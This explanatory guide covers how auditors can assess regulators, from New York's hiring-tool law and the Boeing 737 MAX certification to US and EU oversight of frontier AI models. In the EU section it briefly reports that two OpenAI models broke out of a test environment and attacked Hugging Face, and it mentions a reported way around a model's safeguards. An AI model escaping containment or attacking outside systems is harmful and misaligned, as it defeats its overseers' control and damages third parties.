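Checking files against the regulator's own procedures is quick, and it helps to explain a bad result when auditors repeat the regulator's checks. It is a poor substitute for repeating them, because the procedures themselves may be wrong, as the British guidance on sewage overflows was.

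The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised, among other things, to give complainants clearer instructions, track each complaint from start to finish, consult the technology office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It would not research why so few people complained, set up ways of finding breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some of them.

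The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is accurate in a narrow sense, since 17 potential violations among 32 hand-picked companies don't show that breaches are widespread across the city. But the department had little evidence of any kind, because it had lost most of the test complaints and missed most of the potential problems in the one set of companies it reviewed. It also declined to investigate the 17 potential violations, so whether breaches are widespread remains an open question.

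### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose the Comptroller had drawn 32 companies at random from all those the law covers and found no defects. If a share *p* of all covered companies had a defect, the chance of drawing 32 without one would be (1 − *p*)^32, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9 percent. The auditor could therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the defect rate was no higher than about 9 percent. In a city with 1,000 covered employers, nearly 90 could still be in breach.

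| Cases checked, all clean | Highest defect rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same answer unless the sample is very small. If the auditor finds one defective company among the 32, as the department reported, the upper limit rises to about 14 percent. So even if the department's review had been flawless and its sample random, it would have been weak evidence that nearly all companies complied.

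These limits apply when the sample is a small share of all cases. If a regulator has handled only 40 cases and an auditor samples 32 of them and finds no defects, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that at most one of the other eight is defective. A frontier-model regulator will probably have so few cases in its first years that an auditor may as well check every one.

The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer notices every defect. If the Comptroller was right about all 17 problems, and the department's one was among them, the department's staff noticed one in 17. If 32 companies had one defect each, a reviewer who noticed defects at that rate would still have a 14 percent chance of finding none. A low count of defects from a regulator therefore means very little until somebody has repeated part of the work and measured how much the regulator misses.

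### Employers that published nothing

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers known to have published bias audits. So neither the department's review nor the Comptroller's repeat of it could show anything about employers that used a hiring tool but published no audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. With some follow-up by the researchers, they found 18 employers with a published bias audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a bias audit. Most of the 391 employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the shares may differ for, say, warehouse or restaurant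 work.

The 253 employers without a published bias audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for a bias auditor, or may have received a bad result and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", and they decline to estimate a compliance rate. Among the employers in this group that the law covered, the share that had published a bias audit could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent. If just one in ten of the 253 had used a covered tool, there would have been about 25 hidden breaches, nearly twice the number of employers with a published bias audit.

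Bias audits are also hard to find among larger companies. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent of these companies use software to track job applications. The law does not cover some of that software because it only stores and sorts applications, so the true gap is smaller than these two figures suggest.

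The employers that publish bias audits are probably the ones with the least to hide, so those an auditor would most like to examine are the least likely to be on the list. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US officials start to suspect discrimination. Yet people who carry out bias audits told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue the employer, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine.

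An auditor needs leads that don't depend on the companies' own disclosures. The Comptroller's staff searched recent federal employment discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for users and sellers of hiring tools that might come under the law. The department could also ask the main software vendors which New York employers use their products, then choose some of those employers at random and ask to see the tools at work. When Wright and colleagues wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no authority to investigate further, but an official could have asked for a demonstration.

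Sources disagree about how far the department can go without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. An auditor has to resolve this kind of question before criticising a regulator for not investigating proactively.

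Auditors of frontier-model regulators will have the same difficulty detecting what companies don't report. California's Office of Emergency Services would receive no incident reports from either a developer that has had no serious incidents or one that has concealed three. An auditor could check how the office handled every report it received and never learn of the three. The frontier laws leave companies less room to argue about whether they are covered, because the threshold is a number of computing operations, but someone still has to find out how many operations a developer used.

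### When a regulator chooses not to act

Regulators can fairly answer some of this criticism by saying that they may choose their cases, since no agency can pursue every breach. In 1985, the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce, because the agency has to weigh its resources and priorities. Prisoners on death row had wanted the federal drug regulator to act against the use of drugs in executions. City agencies are not bound by the same federal statute, but the court's reasoning also applies to them.

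New York's department could make a strong case on these grounds. Mayuga told the Council that the previous administration had assigned the law to the department without new resources, and that she favoured an "education-first approach". The department also enforces the city's laws on delivery workers' pay, deceptive selling and much else. In March 2026 a complaint took six months to become an investigation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026). In September the department won a $131.5 million settlement from the delivery company DoorDash, $115 million of it for workers, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports. A commissioner could reasonably think that an hour on unpaid wages does more good than an hour checking a bank's careers page. An auditor who examines only one law will tend to miss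 this trade-off, and will find under-enforcement almost every time.

But discretion covers a decision not to pursue a breach that the regulator knows about. The department reviewed the 32 companies and missed most of the potential problems, and 311 operators sent complainants to the wrong agency. Neither failure was a decision, and limited resources are a poor excuse for them, since the workbook already existed and the technology office had agreed to help.

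Even when a regulator is exercising discretion, an auditor can check whether someone made a decision and recorded the reason. New York State's Division of Human Rights often had no such record for housing discrimination complaints. Auditors reviewed 306 complaints and found that 68 percent had never been entered in the case system, News 12 New Jersey reported. Many were in a filing cabinet labelled "Twilight Zone", where staff put complaints they considered defective. Some may well have been defective, and the division could lawfully have dropped those, but without a record neither the auditors nor its own managers could tell a sensible decision from a lost file. The auditors also found that in nearly half of 175 cases the division had not opened the investigation, or had not notified the accused, within 30 days, a legal deadline over which it had no discretion.

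The invented Model Safety Office made the same mistake on a smaller scale when it dropped a late-report case without recording why. If the office had noted in the file that the report was an hour late because of a power cut, an auditor would have had little to criticise. Since it didn't, the auditor should report the missing reason as a failure but should not assume that the office should have fined the developer.

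Consistency is harder to test. The New York City Comptroller, a different official from the state comptroller, examined how the city's Department of Buildings fined owners of small homes and found that owners in mainly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods had incurred significant fines, according to CityLand. That pattern is a reason to look further, but it could come from biased inspectors, more violations or more complaints from neighbours. To separate these explanations, an auditor has to compare cases that are alike in everything that should matter, such as the type of breach and the owner's record, and see whether the outcomes differ. For a frontier-model regulator, the obvious comparison would be between companies that are close to the government and companies that are not. With perhaps a dozen developers, there would be too few cases for statistics, so the auditor would have to read each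 file closely.

Finally, an auditor can look at the agency's choices as a whole. The Supreme Court left room for an exception where an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties. New York's department has announced nothing close to such a policy, and the city has since moved toward stronger enforcement. Sam Levine became commissioner early in 2026 and in September announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October the department and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). WilmerHale's November survey of the department's work mentions Local Law 144 but describes no case brought under it.

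During the period the Comptroller examined, the department could lawfully wait for complaints. But most of the test complaints got lost, and most applicants could not know they had anything to complain about, so relying on complaints came close to not enforcing the law. The Comptroller could not order the department to change its approach, but the City Council, which wrote the law and votes on the department's budget, can.

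## Checking approvals, exemptions and pre-release reviews

New York's hiring law lets employers use a tool without asking the city first, so officials can only look for breaches afterwards. Other regulators must clear a product before anyone can sell it. Each clearance is a dated decision with a file, so an auditor can reconstruct it.

### Reconstructing an approval

The auditor first finds the rules in force on the date of the decision, including any internal guidance the officials were using, and then collects the evidence the regulator held on that date. A test report that arrived a week later may show that the product was safe, but officials didn't have it when they made the decision.

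The auditor then works out who assessed the evidence. Regulators often rely on tests by the company or an outside laboratory, and the law may allow this. The auditor identifies which tests officials ran or watched, which test reports they read in full, and which results they accepted from a summary.

An exemption should include a reason, any conditions or expiry date, and the signature of someone with the power to grant it. Officials also skip requirements without calling it an exemption. To find those cases, the auditor has to compare the file with every condition in the rules, because officials don't document steps they forgot.

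The auditor compares the product the regulator assessed with the one people are using. If the company has changed the product, the auditor checks whether the change needed a new review and whether it got one.

These checks can change the result considerably. The invented Model Safety Office cleared eight models for hospitals, and two of the files contained only the developer's summary, so the approval gap was two. Suppose the auditor now checks the dates in the other six. Five contain an outside laboratory's results, but in one of these the laboratory had tested a version that the developer replaced before clearance, and in another the results arrived nine days after the official signed. The sixth relied on an exemption that had expired a month earlier. These three cases raise the gap to five out of eight. The auditor should still describe the cases separately, since a late laboratory report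 that confirms the developer's figures is much less worrying than no laboratory test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. The US transport department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, examined that decision in two reports. The first, in June 2020, set out a timeline of events without making recommendations. The second, in February 2021, assessed the FAA's work and made 14 recommendations.

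US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Boeing used this programme to certify the MAX, and World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government. But the FAA needed to understand what was new about the plane to decide sensibly what to delegate.

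Boeing had presented the MCAS software as a modification of an existing system, and at first it was meant to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing made it much more powerful and let it act at low speed too. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

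The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing aircraft model, which led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). As with the British sewage guidance, an auditor who checked the file only against the procedure might have passed it.

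The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations, which covered its certification process and its oversight of the delegation programme. It had already fixed many of the faults, but the inspector general wrote that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). It was still unclear whether the FAA's oversight of Boeing could identify the next high-risk problem.

A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. It also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. A decision to restore an approval therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the original approval. The inspector general later reviewed how the FAA assessed the risk after the crashes and recertified the aircraft. HSToday reports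 that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its overall process, though the auditors also had criticisms.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers do much of the safety testing of their own models, so officials can easily miss a late change, as the FAA did. A developer might give a model new tools or loosen a filter after a government laboratory has finished its tests. An auditor would ask for a list of everything that changed between the last government test and the release, and which officials knew. Several US agencies share the work on frontier models, so officials at one agency may know something that those making the decision at another do not.

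Other parts of the Boeing case don't apply to frontier AI. Boeing employees doing delegated work acted for the FAA, which could take the work back, whereas an AI developer testing its own model acts for itself, without any delegation from the government. The FAA also had detailed technical standards to apply, while officials reviewing a frontier model have few agreed ones. A manufacturer needs approval to change a certified design, but a developer can usually update a model whenever it likes.

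The inspector general also knew which approval to re-examine because of the two crashes. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and soon linked both accidents to the same software. Even so, the inspector general's final report came almost four years after the FAA had certified the plane. A model's part in a cyberattack may never be discovered, so an auditor of AI approvals would have to choose files at random or by how much harm a mistake could cause.

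Medical regulators already approve AI products one at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists more than a thousand AI-enabled devices that it has authorised, so an auditor could draw a random sample and reconstruct each decision. No official audit of this kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The FDA clears most of these devices as substantially equivalent to an earlier one, and an auditor would want to check whether that comparison had hidden something new, as the description of MCAS did. The FDA also lets manufacturers agree in advance how they will update a device's software, so an auditor could compare a company's updates with its agreed plan.

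### Executive Order 14409

Frontier models need no general federal approval in the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review instead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

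The agencies also had to design a framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but in the order they come before release to the trusted partners, which could be weeks earlier. An auditor using the public release date would get the wrong review period for every model.

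The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that a White House official said the framework was finished on schedule. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official's statement is also weak evidence that the benchmark and the threshold are finished, since the order lists them separately.

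The order required the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Semafor reported that, shortly before the government was due to brief companies on the framework, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details. Officials may have consulted them earlier without showing them a text, which an auditor could check in the minutes of any meetings. Checking only whether a framework existed by 1 August would miss this requirement.

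Nobody has published how many developers are taking part. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose review results or who participated, and the framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted its Astra model.

Under an earlier arrangement, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US developer was taking part, but at the end of June Meta still had no agreement to share its models, according to Deccan Herald's *US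 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. None of this shows how many developers have joined the scheme under the June order.

### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed another order, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order does not require them to alter earlier presidential actions, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, and it does not seem to affect the June testing scheme. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That deadline fell on 28 November. The main practical effect for auditors is that they now have to search agency files for both names.

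The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

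The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

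These duties fall on the companies, so if one of them hires nobody, an auditor of the government has no breach to report. A federal task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has a working group on implementing the accord, and an auditor could ask whether it tracks which companies meet their deadlines. The White House set up the task force for 120 days at its first meeting in mid-October, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Unless someone extends it, its term ends in mid-February, only about two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

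### What to measure when there is no approval

Under the June order, a developer can lawfully release a model whatever the government's review finds. The government neither approves nor rejects the model, so an auditor has no approvals to compare with the conditions for granting them. The auditor can still examine how many developers take part, how long reviews take, what findings the government passes on, and what anyone does about them.

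Participation is hard to measure because the scheme depends on developers to ask whether a model is covered. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year that outside experts would call frontier models. The developers ask the NSA about eight of them, its director designates five as covered, and the developers submit all five. Participation among designated models is then 100 percent, although the government has looked at none of the other 12. If the same share of those 12 would have qualified, the scheme missed seven or eight covered models, and true participation is about 40 percent. The true figure would be higher if developers skipped the review mainly for weak models, and lower if they skipped it mainly for their strongest. An auditor should therefore compile a list of releases from public sources and ask the agencies about each one.

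To measure how long a review takes, an auditor needs the dates when the government got working access, when it reported its findings, and when the developer released the model to trusted partners and to the public. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order does not say when the 30 days start, on what grounds officials can extend them, or what happens when they run out. She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power. A very short review does not prove efficiency, since testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do.

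The order tells agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials can lawfully withhold some findings. The auditor can list the serious findings, check whether each reached the developer before release, and look for a recorded reason for any that did not. The auditor then checks whether the developer changed anything and whether the government tested the model again.

When a developer changes or delays a model, the government's review isn't necessarily the reason. Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI held back a model called Astra 6.1 in late September because its own testing found that the model did not meet safety standards. If officials counted every delayed model as a success for the government's scheme, they would be taking credit for OpenAI's decision.

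The version of the model tested also matters. CAISI says developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes sense for measuring dangerous abilities. But the public gets a different version, so a reassuring or alarming score may be a poor guide to the released model.

An auditor could check all this only if the agencies kept records such as these from the start.

| Record | What an auditor could check with it |
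|---|---|
| Every model that a developer submitted or asked about, with the date and exact version | participation, and whether officials ignored any requests |
| Benchmark version, the model's score, the threshold that day, and who made the decision | whether the NSA director treated similar models alike |
| Dates of access, and which safeguards were on during testing | time taken, and whether the tests bear on the released model |
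| Each serious finding, and when the developer received it | whether warnings arrived before release |
| The developer's reply, any fix and any new test | action taken |
| The outcome and the reasons for it | whether officials followed their own standards |
| Any request to delay or limit a release, including spoken ones, with its legal basis | whether a voluntary scheme was voluntary in practice |
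| The trusted partners, and the applicants that officials turned down, with reasons | favouritism |
| Changes to the model after the review | whether the findings still apply |

De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named legal power, with written reasons. Officials would also log waivers and publish yearly figures on the number of models, the length of reviews and the outcomes. Publishing those figures would reveal little about the tests, but an auditor would still need access to the classified results.

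Under the order, the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't rely on money from AI developers, but they do rely on government contracts, including some from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

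### Decisions outside the scheme

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the federal government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for every customer. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and the government believed someone had found a way around them.

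On 26 June the government agreed to let selected US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). An auditor could therefore reconstruct how officials reached that decision, even though the June order created no approvals.

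The rules in force on 12 June were those on export controls. The order's statement about licensing limits only what its section on frontier models authorises, so an auditor could not call the ban a breach of it. The auditor would have to check whether export control law gave the department this power and whether officials had met its conditions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the move an escalation in the use of export controls, so the auditor would have few earlier cases to compare it with.

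The evidence on file is the most contested part. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic said this workaround exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the department may have held evidence it did not share. An auditor with technical help could test the claim by trying the same tasks on other models that were public at the time. If Anthropic was right, the department would have to explain why it had restricted only Anthropic's models.

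It is also unclear who assessed the models for the government. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so an auditor should check whether those testers had a say in the ban. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, cites reports that CAISI staff were under a stop-work order for much of this period. If so, somebody else may have done the technical analysis behind Lutnick's approval, and the file should show who did it and what they tested.

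Permission for selected organisations to use Mythos worked like an exemption. An auditor would want to know who chose them and on what grounds. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have approved access to restricted models and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A company excluded while its competitor was approved would have no published standard to cite if it objected.

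In return for the lifting of the ban, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Deccan Herald's account of the letter, the department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. As reported, these terms are loose enough that an auditor would have trouble showing a breach. But the auditor could check whether the department was following up on them and whether it had also looked at later models.

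The government dealt with OpenAI less formally. In June the White House asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied and restricted the rollout for two weeks, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Hyperdimensional argues that the "voluntary" order had in practice created an involuntary approval system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. Its author states that the post does not represent OpenAI's view. The argument fits what happened in June, but two cases from the first month, before the framework existed, are weak evidence of how the scheme has worked since August.

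A request to a company may leave only an email or a note of a phone call as a record. An auditor who asked the Commerce Department for its formal decisions in June would find the restriction on Anthropic but miss the one on OpenAI, although both kept a new model from most of the people who wanted to use it.

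## Judging enforcement of frontier-model rules when there are few cases

Only about a dozen companies build the strongest models, so anyone auditing the enforcement of frontier-model rules in the next year or two will have very few cases to judge. Auditors can learn something about older regulators by counting penalties, but here there are too few companies and too little time for a count to distinguish a good regulator from an idle one.

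### Why counting fines fails

Suppose a law covers 12 companies, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of committing a breach that deserves a fine. A regulator that caught every breach and fined the company the same day would still have a 66 percent chance of imposing no fines in its first four months, and a 28 percent chance of imposing none in its first year, because no company had committed such a breach.

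Real regulators are much slower. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, the European Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024 and imposed its first fines 13 months later. It has since become bolder, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under that law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If the AI Office moved at the speed of those first cases, an investigation it opened this month would lead to a fine in early 2028.

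An auditor with only a dozen companies to check can at least look at all of them. The measures below work with small numbers, and each has a weakness that the others partly make up for.

| Measure | How to work it out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered developers examined | developers whose evidence officials have assessed, out of all those the law covers | the regulator may not know about every covered developer |
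| Time from incident to first inquiry | days from the incident, and from the day officials learned of it, to their first question | a quick form letter scores well |
| Steps taken up the scale from request to fine | for each developer, the highest step so far, with its date | a developer that cooperates early never moves up |
| Staff against workload | people available, set against the work the law creates | headcounts mix technical staff with lawyers and managers |
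| Reasons for closing cases | closed cases with a written reason that fits the evidence, out of all closed cases | officials may write the reasons afterwards |

The auditor should publish the counts themselves, such as "ten of twelve", because with only twelve companies, a single company changes the percentage by about eight points.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. The requests had gone out by 26 August, 24 days after the powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed them in an interview published that day (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and a Commission spokesman confirmed them the same day (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU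 on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq dates them to 29 August, possibly because Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The Commission doesn't seem to have published its own notice, so the exact date is unclear.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 got questions about copyright, in addition to the safety questions for leading developers. Borak gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data. Those figures add up to about 30, so Borak's version is probably right. The Commission at first named no recipients, but in October Virkkunen confirmed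 that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

An auditor with access to the files could settle this disagreement quickly, because every request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The disagreement matters mainly as a warning against relying on press reports, even for the simplest measures.

In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It enclosed guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation. It sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

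The Office chose the copyright group because something already looked wrong, but it chose the safety group differently. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had left some providers out of the safety group because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. A safety request therefore did not necessarily mean that a developer was under suspicion, and a developer that got none may have had more of the Office's attention than the rest.

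Sending a developer a safety request is not the same as examining it, which makes the share of developers examined harder to calculate. If the law covers 12 developers of the most advanced models and 10 received safety requests, counting requests would give a share of 10 out of 12. The auditor would also have to add any developer that the Office had examined through dialogue. In early November the companies had replied and officials were still analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). At that point the Office had questioned about ten developers on safety and, as far as anyone outside could tell, had not finished examining any of them.

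The figure of 12 is also an assumption. Developers must notify the Commission themselves when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. An auditor should check the Office's list against public releases, as with the White House's voluntary scheme.

### From incident to inquiry

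In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The AI Office couldn't use its formal powers until 2 August.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions specifically about incidents, asking how many there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. That was at least 14 weeks after the Hugging Face attack and 96 days after the powers began. But etailment describes the August requests as a response to the incidents, and measuring to those requests would cut the delay to about a month. An auditor should report both figures and say what each request asked.

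Neither figure includes informal contact. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Office as the Act requires, so officials may well have discussed the attack with OpenAI in August. She also said that the Office had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies' reports had not given it an overall picture, partly because companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

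For each incident, the auditor needs to know when it happened, when the developer found out, when the developer told the Office, and when the press reported it. If the press reported it before the developer told the Office, the developer may have broken its duty to report, and the Office's file should show whether officials asked why. The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, so the Office could ask about earlier incidents too.

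### The steps still open

The AI Office can escalate from private talks to a fine, though it doesn't have to take every step in order.

| Step | What was publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | under way since 2025; number of talks unpublished |
| Formal request for information | about 30 companies, in August |
| Further questions | OpenAI and Anthropic, on 6 November |
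| The Office's own evaluation of a model | none announced; the Commission is building secure test environments |
| Order to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model | none announced |
| Fine | none announced |

If a company's answers to a request are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports. According to Mondaq, ignoring a request can bring the Act's maximum fine for model providers. The quickest way for the Commission to impose a first fine may therefore be to penalize a company for not replying. Such a fine would be proper, but it would be poor evidence that the Office can judge whether a model is safe.

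Because there are only about ten developers, an auditor can write a line on each, giving the highest enforcement step the Office has taken so far, the date, and why it stopped there. The auditor should look closely at cases where officials identified a problem months ago, but the developer hasn't fixed it and the Office hasn't moved to the next step.

Auditors should measure access to models separately. The Next Web reported in the summer that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Until August, the Office had to rely on developers' cooperation. Now a developer can be fined for refusing a formal request, so the number of days between requesting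 a model and being able to test it should fall, and an auditor can check whether it has.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 staff, according to The Next Web. The Swedish news site Dagens PS cites a researcher's estimate of about 35, out of roughly 145 in the whole AI Office. Virkkunen said in a written answer that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. These figures agree fairly well, since some safety staff may work outside the evaluation unit.

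Estimates of how many people the Office needs are much higher. The researcher cited by Dagens PS thinks it will probably need more than 150. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office has a little under a quarter of either number. An auditor should treat both figures as opinions about how ambitious the Office ought to be, because neither comes from the Office's own case records.

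An auditor can do better by estimating how much staff time the tasks require. Suppose that evaluating one model takes four people six weeks, and that half of the 36 staff are free to do it. In 44 working weeks they could evaluate about 33 models. If ten developers each released four models a year, seven would go untested. If an evaluation took ten weeks, the unit could evaluate only 20 models, half of the releases. The Office's timesheets would show whether six or ten weeks is closer to the truth.

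The US aviation regulator had 47 people overseeing Boeing alone, and the regulator's key engineers still missed the change to the 737 MAX's software. The AI Office has fewer than four people per leading developer. The two jobs are different, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the AI Office has more staff than it needs.

Dagens PS reports that recruitment is slow because EU pay scales can't compete with what AI companies offer. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. Measuring the Office's workload would support their argument better than counting its staff.

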